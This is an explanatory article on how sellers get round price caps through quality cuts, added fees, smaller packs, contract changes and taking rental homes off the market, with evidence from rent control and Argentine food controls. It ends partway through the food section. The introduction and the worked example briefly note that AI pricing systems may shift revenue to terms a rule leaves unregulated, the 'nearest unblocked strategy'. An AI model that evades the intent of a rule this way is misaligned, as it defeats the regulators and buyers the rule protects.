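# Price caps and the revenue that moves elsewhere: fees, quality, availability and AI pricing

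## What a price cap leaves the seller free to change

A price cap, or price ceiling, is a legal maximum on what a seller may charge. Governments have capped apartment rents, petrol, groceries, doctors' fees, interest on loans and the commissions that delivery apps charge restaurants, usually to lower costs for buyers. A cap limits the price but not the other terms of the sale, such as what the product is made of, how much of it is in the pack, what the seller adds to the bill, and who can get the product. Economists have long studied how sellers change these terms after a cap, and how much of the saving buyers keep. Companies now also let AI systems set prices, and a system that optimises revenue under a rule may change whatever terms the rule doesn't cover.

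The *headline price* is the price a buyer sees first and compares across sellers, before any fee. A cap is *binding* when it is below the price the seller would otherwise charge, so a cap of 50 on something that sells for 40 has no effect. A *dimension* is anything about the sale that the seller can change: price, fee, quality, quantity, or availability. *Displacement* occurs when a seller responds to a cap on one dimension by recovering revenue or saving costs through an unregulated one. For example, a landlord under a rent cap may make up part of the lost rent by no longer repainting the stairwell. *Salience* is how fully buyers notice a charge when they decide. A fee has full salience if every buyer adds it to the price before choosing, and less if it appears only on the last screen of an online checkout.

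### The textbook diagram and its fixed product

The standard diagram of a price cap has quantity on the horizontal axis and price on the vertical. Demand slopes down, supply slopes up, and without a cap the market settles where they cross. A binding cap is a horizontal line below the crossing. At the lower price, buyers want more and sellers offer less, and the gap is the shortage. In the textbook account, a queue or a lottery then determines who gets the goods, and the loss is the Harberger triangle (named after economist Arnold Harberger), which is the value above cost of the trades that no longer take place.

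According to Mulligan and Tsui (2016), in *The Upside-down Economics of Regulated and Otherwise Rigid Prices*, this diagram implies that a binding cap lowers both spending and the quantity traded, and that buyers benefit as long as the cap is not far below the market price. They regard these results as a special case. The horizontal axis counts units of one unchanging product. For apartments, the demand curve shows what tenants would pay for units in a given state of repair, and the supply curve shows what those units cost to provide. If landlords respond to the cap by repairing less, both curves move, and the old ones no longer show how much landlords will offer or what tenants will pay. The diagram predicts only a shortage because it lets sellers change only the number of units they sell.

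In practice, sellers can change much more. Mulligan and Tsui reproduce figures for American rental housing in 2006, when 23% of the value of output went on bought-in goods and services, 22% on depreciation (a rough stand-in for normal repairs) and 5% on staff. A landlord can cut any of these. They also cite Yoram Barzel's account of American price controls on petrol, under which stations sold lower octane, left out additives, opened for fewer hours and insisted on cash. During the Second World War, manufacturers responded to a price cap on candy bars by putting less candy in each bar. Regulators tried to prevent this by tying the cap to the weight printed on the wrapper, but they had not noticed that bars had until then weighed more than the wrapper stated, so manufacturers could still shrink them and comply.

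Even if the product stays the same, the diagram doesn't show which buyers get it. *Regulated Prices, Rent-Seeking, and Consumer Surplus* (Bulow and Klemperer, 2012) covers rationed goods that do not necessarily go to the buyers who value them most. It proves that in an otherwise competitive market with a convex demand curve (one that flattens as the price falls), a cap always leaves consumers worse off as a group if supply responds more strongly to price than demand does.

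A seller under a price cap can also change where a product is available without changing the product itself, which makes a shortage more harmful. Under a uniform cap, a tanker of petrol earns the same revenue in every town, so the supplier fills the market with the lowest delivery cost until nobody there wants more, then moves on to the next cheapest. The last markets in line get nothing. Albrecht, Tabarrok and Whitmeyer (2026), in *Chaos and Misallocation under Price Controls*, prove that this all-or-nothing pattern is the normal outcome, and that a one-cent difference in delivery cost can redirect the whole flow as easily as a one-dollar difference. Their example is February 1974, when the United States was short of about 9% of its petrol. More than 90% of the stations surveyed in Connecticut and Massachusetts had run dry or were limiting purchases, while Idaho, Montana, Utah, Hawaii and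 Wyoming reported no trouble. They estimate that the loss from sending petrol to the wrong places was between 1 and 9 times the Harberger triangle. The range is wide because it depends on what drivers in the states that ran short would have paid, which nobody observed. They acknowledge that contracts and stored petrol soften the pattern in real markets.

### Cheung and Spence

Steven Cheung's "A Theory of Price Control" (1974) grew out of rent control in Hong Kong, where the legal rent on pre-war buildings had fallen to about a tenth of the market rent. The flats were still worth the market rent to somebody, but the law stopped the landlord from collecting the difference and gave nobody else a clear right to it. Cheung called this difference non-exclusive income. He argued that such income tends to dissipate, because people use up time and resources competing for it or let the asset behind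 it run down. Since everyone involved loses from this waste, they look for ways to limit it, either by using the good differently or by writing a different contract, and choose whichever loses them the least. In Hong Kong, tenants sublet parts of their flats and landlords let out the rooftops to squatters.

Cheung's account focuses on the gap between the capped price and the market price, and on which term of the sale is cheapest to change. It does not show how much quality will fall, because that requires knowing what a seller gains from quality.

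Spence (1975) analyzed a monopolist who chooses quality as well as price. When the monopolist improves the product, the price it can charge for a given number of units rises by what the improvement is worth to the marginal buyer, who was only just willing to buy. The benefit to society, however, depends on what the improvement is worth to the average buyer. If the keenest customers care much more about quality than the marginal buyer does, the seller will provide too little of it. A regulator who wants to correct this cannot learn the average valuation from market prices and has to find it some other way.

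A cap adds a second problem, because the seller can no longer recover the cost of an improvement through a higher price. The only reward left is the margin on the extra units the improvement helps to sell, and a lower cap shrinks that margin. Spence showed that a price-regulated monopoly supplies less quality than is best for society. Beil, Kaserman and Ford (1995) report in *Entry and Product Quality Under Price Regulation* that people have used this result to justify regulating quality as well as price in electricity and telecommunications.

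The result is less general than that use of it suggests. Beil and colleagues extended the analysis to markets with several firms and found that price regulation can leave quality too high or too low, depending on how each firm expects its rivals to react. Spence's monopoly is a special case, and letting new firms enter moves quality closer to the right level whether it starts too high or too low. *Regulation and Product Quality in a Multiproduct Firm* (1988) models a monopolist that sells several grades of a product to different kinds of buyer. In that model, a maximum price lowers the quality offered to buyers who will pay a lot for quality and raises the quality offered to those who will not. The likely reason is that the seller makes its cheap grade worse than necessary to keep richer customers from switching to it, and a cap on the price of the expensive grade reduces the profit it would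 lose if they switched. It is therefore reasonable as a first guess that a cap will lower quality when a single seller offers a single product, but not that it will do so across a whole product range.

### When worse quality makes buyers want more

Spence assumed that each buyer takes one unit, and called the assumption inessential. Mulligan and Tsui disagree, and much of what is new in their model comes from dropping it. They model a competitive market with identical sellers and identical buyers. Buyers want a service, Y, which depends on the number of units they buy, n, and the quality of those units, q. In their running example, fresh produce, n is the ounces bought, q is the fraction that is edible, and Y = n × q is the number of edible ounces. The law caps the price per ounce bought, not per edible ounce.

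Without a cap, grocers spend money on chilling, sorting and prompt delivery. Under a cap, a grocer who keeps this up loses money on the last ounce sold, so grocers cut quality until supplying one more ounce costs only the capped price. The effect on demand depends on the elasticity η, which measures how strongly demand for edible food responds to its price, and the elasticity σ, which measures how readily buyers can make up for poor quality with a larger quantity. If σ exceeds η, shoppers will pay more for an additional ounce of lettuce when quality falls, because they need extra to allow for what they throw away.

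Mulligan and Tsui describe cases where a cap seems to have raised the number of units sold. Japanese doctors, paid a capped fee per visit, often told patients to come back, and split injections in half so that patients needed two visits. Cuba holds the retail price of eggs far below what it would otherwise be, and the eggs come in trays of 30, without lids or refrigeration. Egg consumption per head there is about the world average.

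Meeting the extra demand takes more land and labour, which can raise their prices and push the cost of supplying an ounce back above the cap. Grocers comply by cutting quality again, shoppers buy still more to compensate, and costs rise once more. Each grocer takes the prices of land and labour as given, but together they defeat one another's attempts to comply. Mulligan and Tsui measure this feedback with a single number, β, the market multiplier. Lowering the cap a little reduces quality by an amount proportional to 1/(1 − β). At β = 0 there is no feedback, at β = 0.5 the fall in quality doubles, and as β approaches 1 the fall becomes very large. When β is above 1, no small adjustment is available, so even if the cap is only slightly below the market price, quality falls to a much lower level before the market settles. Mulligan and Tsui liken this process to the "death spirals" of insurance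 markets.

Their numerical example shows how large the drop can be. With fairly ordinary cost and demand functions, the uncapped market trades 0.75 units of quality 1 at a price of 0.25, and β is 24/23, just over 1. If the price is fixed at 0.25, that outcome becomes unstable, and there are two stable outcomes. One is close by, at a quality of about 1.02. The other has about 0.84 units at a quality of 0.36, and the market ends up there if quality starts to slip. Buyers then pay the same price per unit and buy more units, but the service they receive (units times quality) falls from 0.75 to about 0.30. The same functions imply that consumer surplus (what buyers would have been willing to pay, less what they do pay) falls by more than four fifths, while the sellers' surplus rises by about two fifths.

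So a price cap can benefit producers. Sellers in a competitive market compete on quality as well as price, which reduces their earnings, and a cap weakens the competition on quality. Producers gain exactly when β exceeds 1/(1 + θ), where θ measures how easily the industry can get more or less of the inputs that go into quality. When θ is high, sellers earn little on those inputs, so they lose little by using fewer of them.

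Nobody has shown that a real market has a multiplier above 1. Mulligan and Tsui note that few if any statistical studies of actual caps have looked for the several equilibria their theory allows, so the spiral remains theoretical. The milder version, in which β is below 1 and quality falls gradually, requires much weaker assumptions. Their model also implies that sales may rise after a cap only because people are buying more of a worse product. A rise in sales is therefore weaker evidence than economists sometimes assume that a monopolist had been restricting supply and that the cap did good.

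A seller can also charge fees that the price cap does not cover. Mulligan and Tsui's model deliberately leaves out such cases, in which part of what the buyer spends falls outside the regulated price.

### Hidden fees where no cap exists

A fee that appears beside a capped price could have appeared without the cap. In *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, Gabaix and Laibson (2006) set out to explain why banks, hotels and printer makers hide charges that they could disclose almost for free, even in markets with many competitors and no limit on the headline price.

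Gabaix and Laibson use an imaginary Hilton as an example. A room costs the hotel $100 to supply, and a guest who didn't think about extras when booking spends another $20 on parking, telephone calls and room service, which for simplicity cost the hotel nothing. Competition pushes the advertised room rate down to $80, where the hotel breaks even. A rival called Transparent charges $100 with everything included and tells the public about Hilton's extras. The campaign fails because a guest who has learned about the extras can avoid them at an inconvenience worth $10, by bringing a mobile phone or taking a taxi, and so gets the Hilton room for the equivalent of $90, which is still less than Transparent charges. They call this the curse of debiasing. Customers who understand the fees are less profitable for every firm, so no firm has a reason to explain them.

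In general, hiding the charge is an equilibrium whenever the share of unaware buyers is greater than e/f, where e is the cost of avoiding the extra and f is the most a firm can charge for it. For the Hilton numbers, e/f is one half. Each firm then charges the full f, and competition pushes the headline price below cost by the average fee income per customer. If buyers cannot avoid the charge, and some stay unaware even when a firm advertises it, hiding it is the only equilibrium.

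Surveys cited by Gabaix and Laibson suggest that many buyers may not know the full cost of what they buy. Only 3% of printer owners said they had known the cost of printing when they bought the machine, and in a British survey about half of bank customers had no idea what their own bank charged for common services. Gabaix and Laibson point out that neither figure proves that firms hid this information, since it can be hard to find for other reasons.

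When enough buyers overlook fees, competition alone produces a low headline price and a large fee. Finding that pattern in a market with a price cap therefore does not show what the cap contributed.

### A worked example

The options can be compared in one small model with invented numbers. A single seller faces the demand

Q = 80 + q − p,

where Q is units sold, p is the total a buyer pays per unit and q is quality. Each extra point of quality is worth 1 to every buyer. A unit costs 20 + q²/40 to make, so quality is cheap at first and gets steadily dearer.

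With no cap, the seller raises quality until one more point of quality adds as much to unit cost as it is worth to a buyer, which happens at q = 20. The unit cost is then 30, the most profitable price is 65, and the seller sells 35 units at a margin of 35, for a profit of 1,225. All buyers value quality alike, so the gap Spence found between marginal and average buyers does not arise, and 20 is also the best quality for society. Any drop in quality below 20 after a cap is imposed is due to the cap.

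Now the law caps the headline price at 50. If the seller complies and changes nothing else, demand rises to 50 units, the margin shrinks to 20 and profit falls to 1,000. There is no shortage, because the seller still makes money on every unit and is willing to serve every buyer. The seller, a monopolist, had been holding sales down, and the cap partly reverses that.

But quality 20 no longer pays. One point less would save about 1 on each of 50 units, or 50 in all, and would lose one sale worth 20. Before the cap the same step would have saved 35 and lost 35. So the seller cuts, and goes on cutting until saving and loss balance again. That means choosing q to maximise

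(50 − 20 − q²/40) × (80 + q − 50),

which gives q² + 20q − 400 = 0, or q ≈ 12.4. The unit cost drops to about 23.8, sales are about 42.4 and profit is about 1,109. The seller has won back a little under half of the 225 the cap took away.

The seller does better with a fee. Suppose the cap applies only to the headline price, and the seller adds a mandatory fee of 15 that every buyer notices in full. Buyers again pay 65 in total and buy 35 units of quality 20, so profit is again 1,225.

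| | Quality | Total paid per unit | Units sold | Profit | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 20 | 65 | 35 | 1,225 | 612.5 |
| Cap of 50, plain compliance | 20 | 50 | 50 | 1,000 | 1,250 |
| Cap of 50, quality cut | 12.4 | 50 | 42.4 | 1,109 | 897 |
| Cap of 50, fee of 15 | 20 | 65 | 35 | 1,225 | 612.5 |

The seller would rather add a fee than cut quality, and would rather cut quality than simply comply. The fee ranks first because it is the closest thing to the price increase the law forbids. AI safety researchers call the corresponding option for a blocked optimiser its nearest unblocked strategy. With quality left at 20, a fee of about 4.25 already earns as much as the best quality cut. This ranking assumes that adding a fee is legal and doesn't hurt the seller's reputation. If a rule bans fees, the quality cut is the best choice left.

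If quality stays the same, the cap raises consumer surplus from 612.5 to 1,250, a gain of 637.5. (With this demand curve, consumer surplus is half the square of units sold.) The quality cut reduces that gain by roughly 55%, to about 285, and the fee removes all of it. The quality cut is more wasteful than the fee, because buyers lose about 353 and the seller gains only 109. The remaining 244 goes to nobody, much as Cheung's first proposition would suggest.

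A tighter cap can also make the product unavailable. At a cap of 30, a unit of quality 20 sells for exactly what it costs to make, so the seller can stay in business only by lowering quality below 20. At a cap of 20 or below, the seller can't cover the cost at any level of quality and stops selling the product.

When fees are less salient than prices, sellers have a reason to charge them even without a cap. Suppose there is no cap and buyers count only half of any fee when they decide. The seller can post a price of 50, add a fee of 15 and still collect 65 per unit, but buyers behave as if the price were 57.50. Sales are then 42.5 instead of 35, and profit is 1,487.50 instead of 1,225. A lower posted price with a bigger fee would raise profit further. If a legislature later capped the posted price at 50, an observer might well blame the cap for the fee, though the seller had been charging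 it all along. To attribute a fee to a cap, one has to know what the fee would have been without it, using evidence from the same sellers before the cap or from similar sellers in places that never had one.

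## Rent control, maintenance and the withdrawal of homes

Rent control gives sellers more time to respond than most price caps do. A tenancy can last for decades and a building for a century, so a landlord who can't raise the rent can put off maintenance, sell the flat, or wait. Early laws froze rents outright. In November 1943, for example, New York City froze them at their March 1943 level. Most newer laws, often called second-generation controls, allow a limited increase each year, and some let the landlord charge a market rent when a new tenant moves in.

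### The landlord's options

Landlords can usually respond to rent control most quickly by spending less on repairs. They have the usual reason to cut quality under a cap, and they also know that another tenant will take a flat renting far below its market value even if it is in poor condition. Selling takes longer but can bring in more. A buyer who plans to live in the flat pays the market price and no rent, so landlords convert rented buildings into condominiums (individually owned flats). A landlord can also keep a flat empty, either to sell it without a tenant or because reletting would cost more than the legal rent brings in. Where the law covers only ordinary leases, the landlord can charge more than the cap by offering the same flat furnished or for six months at a time.

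A landlord's most profitable response to a rent cap depends on the rest of the law. Suppose new windows cost 6,000 and make a flat worth 100 a month more to tenants (invented numbers). Without a cap, the landlord raises the rent by 100 and recovers the cost in 60 months. Under a cap well below the market rent, the landlord earns nothing from the new windows because the rent can't rise to reflect their value to the tenant.

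Many laws therefore include an allowance for improvements. *Does Rent Control Affect Housing Quality?* (Bressler, 2026) describes New York's allowance before 2019, which let a landlord who renovated a flat permanently add a fortieth or a sixtieth of the cost to the monthly rent. For windows that cost 6,000, a sixtieth adds 100 a month, which gives the landlord the same reason to install them as in a free market. A fortieth adds 150, which is more than the windows are worth to the tenant, so it rewards work that nobody would have chosen to pay for. Such allowances cover new equipment but not routine upkeep, so a landlord may make more money by letting a boiler fail and claiming for a replacement than by servicing it.

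*Vacancy decontrol* lets the landlord charge the market rent when a tenant leaves. Repairs then bring a return, but only from the next tenant, so if the present one stays eight more years, new windows earn nothing until then. The landlord also has less reason to sell, leave the flat empty or use an exempt contract, since the next ordinary lease will pay the market rent anyway, but has a strong reason to want the present tenant gone. New York had a different version until 2019, under which a flat permanently left regulation if it fell vacant once its legal rent had passed about $2,774 a month. This rewarded landlords both for renovating and for replacing tenants.

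A housing code sets a minimum condition for rented homes and penalizes landlords who fall below it. Landlords weigh the cost of a repair against the likely penalty. A code doesn't stop a building in good condition from declining to the legal minimum. It also raises the cost of letting a flat, while an empty flat has no tenant to report faults. Suppose a long tenancy ends and the flat needs 50,000 of work before it can legally be let again. If letting it would bring in 200 a month more than leaving it empty, the work would take almost 21 years to pay for itself, even before interest. Many owners would leave the flat empty and hope for a change in the law.

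### The evidence on repairs

Some of the most detailed figures on repairs come from New York in 1968, after 25 years of strict control. Gyourko and Linneman (1990), in *Rent Controls and Rental Housing Quality*, used a survey of 10,281 flats in which census staff rated each building as sound, deteriorating or dilapidated. Among controlled flats, 31.3% were in deteriorating or dilapidated buildings, compared with 4.6% of uncontrolled flats. Much of that gap reflects age, because the controlled flats were in buildings built before February 1947.

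Gyourko and Linneman therefore estimated the effect of control among buildings of the same age group, borough and height. In Manhattan, a pre-1947 building of fewer than seven storeys had about a 63% chance of being sound if its flats were uncontrolled and 54% if they were controlled. The difference for such buildings was about 7.5 percentage points in Brooklyn and the Bronx and 3.4 points in Queens. In high-rises it was below 1 point everywhere.

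The high-rise result partly reflects the method. The statistical model estimates a single effect of control on the odds that a building is sound, and applies it to every building. At the average rent saving, control multiplies those odds by roughly 0.7. About 98% of old Manhattan high-rises were sound anyway, so a 30% cut in the odds makes few of them unsound. The result therefore shows that few high-rises were in bad condition, but not that control did them no harm. Gyourko and Linneman also report an effect of about 4 points for low-rise Manhattan buildings built from 1947 to 1959. That figure is an extrapolation, since they say the controlled flats of 1968 were in older buildings.

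Even the 9 points may be too high, because "pre-1947" groups a tenement of 1880 with an apartment block of 1940, and the old flats that had left control by 1968 included some with very high rents, which were probably in better buildings to begin with. The surveyors also saw mainly hallways and exteriors, so they may have missed repairs inside the flats, which tenants with low rents have good reason to do themselves. Gyourko and Linneman found weak evidence of this, with each additional $1,000 a year in rent savings raising the chance of a sound building by about half a point.

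Following the same homes over time removes some of these problems. In *The effect of rent control on housing quality change*, Moon and Stotsky (1993) tracked New York flats between 1978 and 1987. They used a Markov model, which estimates the chance that a flat in one condition will be in another at the next survey. Their model allowed for flats that never change and for differences between flats that the survey did not record. They found "some support" for the belief that rent control makes housing deteriorate, and called for more research.

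*The Effect of Second Generation Rent Controls* (1985), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, tested the newer and milder laws. It linked records of the same dwellings across two surveys in eight metropolitan areas, half of which had rent control. Quality was 7.1% lower in the controlled areas in 1974 and 13.5% lower in 1977. With only eight areas, other differences between the cities could explain the gap in any one year. They are less likely to explain why the gap widened, which is consistent with repairs being postponed over several years.

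Massachusetts provides evidence from the removal of rent control, which its voters abolished in a 1994 referendum. *Out of control* (Sims, 2007) compared homes in the Boston area before and after the change, using American Housing Survey data from 1985 to 1998. It found that rent control had reduced rents substantially and led to some deterioration, mostly in smaller items. Rent control had little effect on new construction but encouraged owners to take homes off the rental market. The data end about three years after decontrol, so the estimate would not include later repairs.

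New York's 2019 reform is a more recent test, with far more data. The law ended vacancy decontrol at high rents, made it harder to convert rental buildings into condominiums, and limited the spending on a flat that landlords could recover through higher rents to $15,000 over 15 years. It also made rent increases for building-wide work, such as new boilers and roofs, smaller and temporary. Applications for those increases fell from an average of 118 a month to 23. In a preliminary draft, Bressler compares 36,104 buildings that contained rent-stabilised flats with 17,805 that did not, from 2015 to 2024. After the reform, violations in the most serious class, which includes lead paint and lack of heat, rose by about 21% in the stabilised buildings relative to the others. Tenants' complaints rose by 8%. Violations took 23 days longer to close, on a base of about 100 days. The chance that a landlord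 took out an alteration permit fell by 11% according to the draft's text, but by closer to 14% according to its table of estimates.

Violations began to rise in the second half of 2019, before the pandemic, so the pandemic alone is unlikely to explain the increase. But the result depends on which buildings are compared. In the simpler versions of the analysis, stabilised and other buildings were already following different trends before 2019, and that earlier difference disappears only when Bressler compares buildings with similar past violation rates. Complaints may also have risen because tenants who feel safer in their homes report problems more readily, and complaints lead to inspections. The fall in permits does not depend on tenants' reports. In an earlier study that Bressler cites, New York University's Furman Center found no clear change in the first nine months, but it looked only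 at trends and warned that effects on quality might take years to appear.

Kholodilin (2024), in *Rent Control*, summarises a review of 206 works on rent control from 1967 to 2024. Of the 20 studies that examined housing quality, 15 found a decline, 5 found no effect and none found an improvement. Among the published studies, 11 found a decline and 2 found no effect. This tally gives weak and strong studies equal weight and doesn't measure how large the declines were. Still, if rent control had no effect on quality, some studies should have found improvements by chance. Rent control therefore probably lowers quality, and the better-measured estimates suggest a moderate decline.

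### San Francisco: homes that left the rental market

A study of repairs covers only the homes that landlords still let. The clearest evidence on homes they withdraw comes from San Francisco. The city's 1979 rent control law exempted owner-occupied buildings of up to four units, on the grounds that small landlords were less driven by profit. Larger businesses then bought such buildings and kept the exemption by selling a small share of each to someone who lived there. In November 1994, voters narrowly removed the exemption, which brought small buildings built in 1979 or earlier under rent control. Newer buildings remained uncontrolled. The law limited annual rent increases to 60% of inflation, but landlords could reset the rent between tenants.

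In *The Effects of Rent Control Expansion on Tenants, Landlords, and Inequality*, Diamond, McQuade and Qian (2018) used this cut-off as a natural experiment. They traced people who were renting in small buildings at the end of 1993 and compared those in buildings from 1900 to 1979 with those in buildings from 1980 to 1990 in the same postal district. The results were similar when they limited the older group to buildings from 1960 to 1979, which were closer in age to the uncontrolled ones.

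Rent control helped tenants stay in their homes. Between 2000 and 2004, about 18% of the uncontrolled group still lived at their 1993 address, and rent control raised that share by 3.5 percentage points, or roughly a fifth. It raised the share still living anywhere in San Francisco by 4.5 points, so most of the people who stayed in their flats because of rent control would otherwise have left the city. The gains were larger for older tenants and for those who had already been in their homes for several years.

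Landlords responded over a longer period. By the late 2000s, the number of renters in the newly controlled buildings had fallen about 15% from its early-1990s level, relative to the comparison group. The number of owners living there had risen by about 8% of that early-1990s level. Controlled buildings were 8 percentage points more likely to become condominiums or a similar form of shared ownership. The number of renters in flats still under control fell more, by about 25%, because some owners had rebuilt and let new flats that the law did not cover.

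The response was strongest where house prices were rising fastest, and it took different forms in different parts of the city.

| Effect of control on small buildings | Areas with fast-rising prices | Areas with slow-rising prices |
|---|---|---|
| Renters living there | −21% | −11% |
| Owners living there | +12% | +6% |
| Conversion to condominiums | +10% | +5.8% |
| Demolition and rebuilding | +3.2% | +9.3% |

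Diamond and colleagues suggest that planning rules made rebuilding difficult in the expensive areas, so landlords there converted existing buildings instead. In those fast-rising areas, rent-controlled tenants over 40 who had moved in less than four years before the end of 1993 were less likely to stay than similar tenants without rent control. Landlords could evict a tenant in order to move in themselves, evict everyone in order to leave the rental business, or pay a tenant to go. Vacancy decontrol made all of these more profitable, because landlords could charge the next tenant the market rent.

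San Francisco also complicates the evidence on quality. Controlled buildings received about 4.6% more permits for major alterations per unit than the comparison group, partly because turning a rental building into condominiums takes a lot of work. Nobody recorded residents' actual incomes, but Diamond and colleagues infer from the neighbourhoods they had come from that the upgraded buildings attracted residents with incomes at least 18% higher than in comparable uncontrolled buildings. A rent cap can therefore improve a city's housing stock on average while the flats that remain under the cap get worse.

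The effect on rents across the city is less certain. The working-paper version by Diamond and colleagues estimates an increase of 5.1%, while the later version says only that the loss of supply "likely" raised rents. The estimate comes from a model, because nobody could observe San Francisco without the 1994 law. Small buildings made up about 44% of the city's rental housing in 1990, so a 15% loss within them was at most 6 or 7% of all rented homes. The new owner-occupiers also no longer competed for rented flats, so the rise in rents depends on how many of them would otherwise have rented in San Francisco and how many came from elsewhere because the condominiums were there.

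In a research brief, Diamond and colleagues estimate that the higher rents cost residents $2.9 billion in present terms. Future residents bear 42% of this cost and existing residents bear 58%. As a group, existing residents still gain once the benefits to covered tenants are included. But an existing resident renting an uncontrolled flat would have paid the higher rent without receiving any of those benefits.

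### Furnished and seasonal lets

A landlord who wants to keep letting a flat can look for a contract that the cap does not cover. Germany's *Mietpreisbremse* (rent brake), introduced in 2015, limits the rent on a new lease in tight housing markets to 10% above the local reference rent. Lets for temporary use are exempt. Furnished flats are covered, but the landlord may add a surcharge for the furniture, and according to iwd's *Neue Regeln für möbliertes Wohnen* (2026), the rules for calculating it are inconsistent and hard to follow. A tenant who cannot tell how much of the rent is for the furniture cannot easily show that the rest exceeds the limit.

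Furnished and temporary lets made up over 30% of housing adverts in German cities with more than 500,000 people at the end of 2024, up from about 15% in 2012, according to a study for the federal building research institute (BBSR) cited by Oberst and Voigtländer (2026). In its foreword to the study, the institute says landlords look for loopholes and find them (BBSR, 2026), but Oberst and Voigtländer argue that evasion is only part of the explanation.

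Wunderflats (2026), a platform for furnished temporary lets, cites an analysis by the ifo Institute, an economic research body, which puts such lets at only 0.7 to 0.8% of Germany's rental stock and finds no systematic displacement of ordinary lets. The company has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the two sets of figures are compatible because one covers adverts in big cities, including furnished flats on permanent leases, and the other covers furnished temporary homes nationwide.

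A flat let for six months at a time also appears in the adverts far more often than one whose tenant stays for ten years. If 75 out of 10,000 rented flats are temporary lets advertised twice a year, and a tenth of the others change tenants each year, temporary lets account for about 13% of adverts. If ordinary tenants start to move half as often, that share rises to about 23%, although no landlord has switched contracts. Tenants do stay longer when market rents rise sharply. Rathaus Bremen (2026), the city's government, reports that average asking rents in Germany's 14 largest cities doubled between 2010 and 2024. The rise in the share of adverts therefore overstates how many homes have switched to temporary lets, and measuring by how much would require counting the homes.

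Demand for furnished temporary homes has also grown. Prognos' *Bedarf und Wirkungen möblierten Wohnens auf Zeit* (2026) acknowledges that their share of adverts has risen especially in large cities with the rent brake, but attributes much of the growth to foreign workers on temporary residence permits and to students and trainees from abroad. These people go to the cities where housing is tight enough for the brake to apply. A comparison of cities with and without the brake therefore cannot separate the brake's effect from that of demand unless it accounts for migration.

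Germany's justice ministry responded to the loophole in February 2026 with a draft law that set a flat surcharge of 5% of the basic rent for a fully furnished flat and restricted temporary leases. By September, the dispute was about a time limit of six months, with a possible two more. *Sechs plus zwei Monate reichen nicht*, a statement from Zeitwohnwerk, a network of temporary-housing providers, called this too short for many workers and families. The landlords' association Haus & Grund Deutschland argued in *Möbliertes Wohnen nicht weiter regulieren* (2026) that the rent brake already covers furnished homes and needs no change. The tenants' association Berliner Mieterverein welcomed the general approach in *Anhörung zum Mietrechtsreform-Paket II* (2026) but warned that the furniture surcharge still left loopholes. Experts at a parliamentary hearing in October were divided, as the Bundestag's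 *Pro und Contra zu geplanten Neuregelungen im Mietrecht* (2026) records.

Berlin had already used planning law to restrict furnished temporary letting. Since 18 April 2026, the city has told its districts to treat such letting in 82 protected neighbourhoods as a change of use that needs permission, and to refuse that permission. Wunderflats' *Berliner Milieuschutz-Vorschrift schadet Standort und Menschen, Musterverfahren angekündigt* (2026) calls the rule unlawful and announces a test case.

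Catalonia has had a similar gap. Since March 2024 it has capped rents on new ordinary leases in areas with housing shortages, under Spain's 2023 housing law. Seasonal leases, intended for people who need a home for a limited period, were outside the cap, so a landlord could offer an eleven-month contract to someone who planned to stay for years. In December 2025 the Catalan parliament passed a law extending the cap to seasonal lets for purposes such as work or study, but not to holiday lets. The Catalan law depends on why the tenant needs the home, which a landlord can misstate. Germany's proposed time limit is easier to check, but it also affects people who need a flat for only nine months.

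### The defenders' case

Massachusetts is debating rent control again. Hoang and Paul (2026), in *The fastest way to ease the housing crisis?*, argue that rising rents are driving teachers, nurses and restaurant workers out of the communities they serve, and that more than half of the state's renters spend at least a third of their income on rent. Supporters had hoped to put rent control to a state-wide vote, but in June 2026 the state's highest court ruled the initiative unconstitutional and removed it from the ballot (Schofield and Ferland, 2026, *Tenants 'blindsided' by Supreme Judicial Court ruling on rent control measure*).

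The evidence supports defenders of rent control on security for existing tenants. Kholodilin counts 56 of 65 studies that find rent control lowers controlled rents, and 25 of 26 that find tenants move less often. Kholodilin lists reduced mobility among the harms because people may stay in homes that no longer suit them. In San Francisco, however, many of those who stayed would otherwise have had to leave the city. The measured increase of 3.5 percentage points in tenants staying also understates the benefit, because tenants who would have stayed anyway paid less rent.

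A tenant might also accept some disrepair in exchange for a low rent. In the 1968 New York data, controlled tenants saved an average of $2,125 a year in 1984 dollars, and at least those with the largest savings may have thought this worth a 9-point higher chance of living in an unsound building. Gyourko and Linneman rejected this defence of rent control because their other work had found that the savings did very little to redistribute income.

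Defenders also argue that the law can require repairs, as it does in New York. Landlords there must correct the most dangerous class of violation within 24 hours and the next most serious within 30 days, and for some violations tenants can pay their rent to a court until the work is complete. Yet violations in stabilised buildings already took about 100 days to close before the 2019 reform. Some of that delay may be paperwork, since a case stays open until an inspector checks the repair or the landlord certifies it. The legal duty to repair did not prevent the decline that Bressler measured, though it may have limited it.

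Sims found mostly minor maintenance problems under rent control, and a quarter of the quality studies in Kholodilin's count found no damage. These results are evidence against the claim that rent control generally ruins buildings, but they have less bearing on supply. Sims also found that homes left the rental market, and 12 of the 16 supply studies in Kholodilin's count report a decline.

A more ambitious defence of rent control holds that landlords withdraw homes because the law lets them, and that a city can stop this by restricting conversions. San Francisco gives this some support, since landlords there withdrew homes by converting them to condominiums or replacing them with new buildings exempt from rent control. New York restricted conversions in 2019 by raising the share of tenants who must agree from 15% to 51%, but the same law also cut landlords' returns on improvements. The later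 rise in violations therefore cannot show whether restricting conversions alone would have harmed maintenance.

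## Food price controls, new varieties and smaller packs

A supermarket sells tens of thousands of products, whereas a landlord under rent control has only one flat to offer a given tenant. Governments that control food prices usually control only a few products, so the shop can raise the price of an uncontrolled brand on the same shelf. The manufacturer can launch a version that is not on the government's list, or put less in the packet.

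### Argentina's price agreements

Between 2007 and 2015, Argentina's government repeatedly agreed prices with supermarkets and manufacturers for particular products, but not for other brands and sizes. The best-known scheme, *Precios Cuidados* ("cared-for prices"), began in January 2014 with about 200 products. The government had interfered with the official inflation figures since 2007, so measuring the effects of the agreements required separate data.

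In *Targeted Price Controls on Supermarket Products*, Aparicio and Cavallo (2021) used prices that software collected daily from supermarket websites. The records cover more than 50,000 products, including about 1,400 whose prices the government controlled at some point. With daily prices for both controlled and uncontrolled products, they could see whether a control slowed inflation in general or only held down the prices of the listed items.

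The controls had a small effect on inflation, and that effect reversed soon after the government lifted them. In a hypothetical economy where prices rise by 25% a year, a product whose price is frozen for six months ends up about 11% cheaper than it would have been. If controlled products make up 5% of food spending, average food prices are then about half a percent lower. When the freeze ends, sellers raise their prices to catch up and that reduction disappears.

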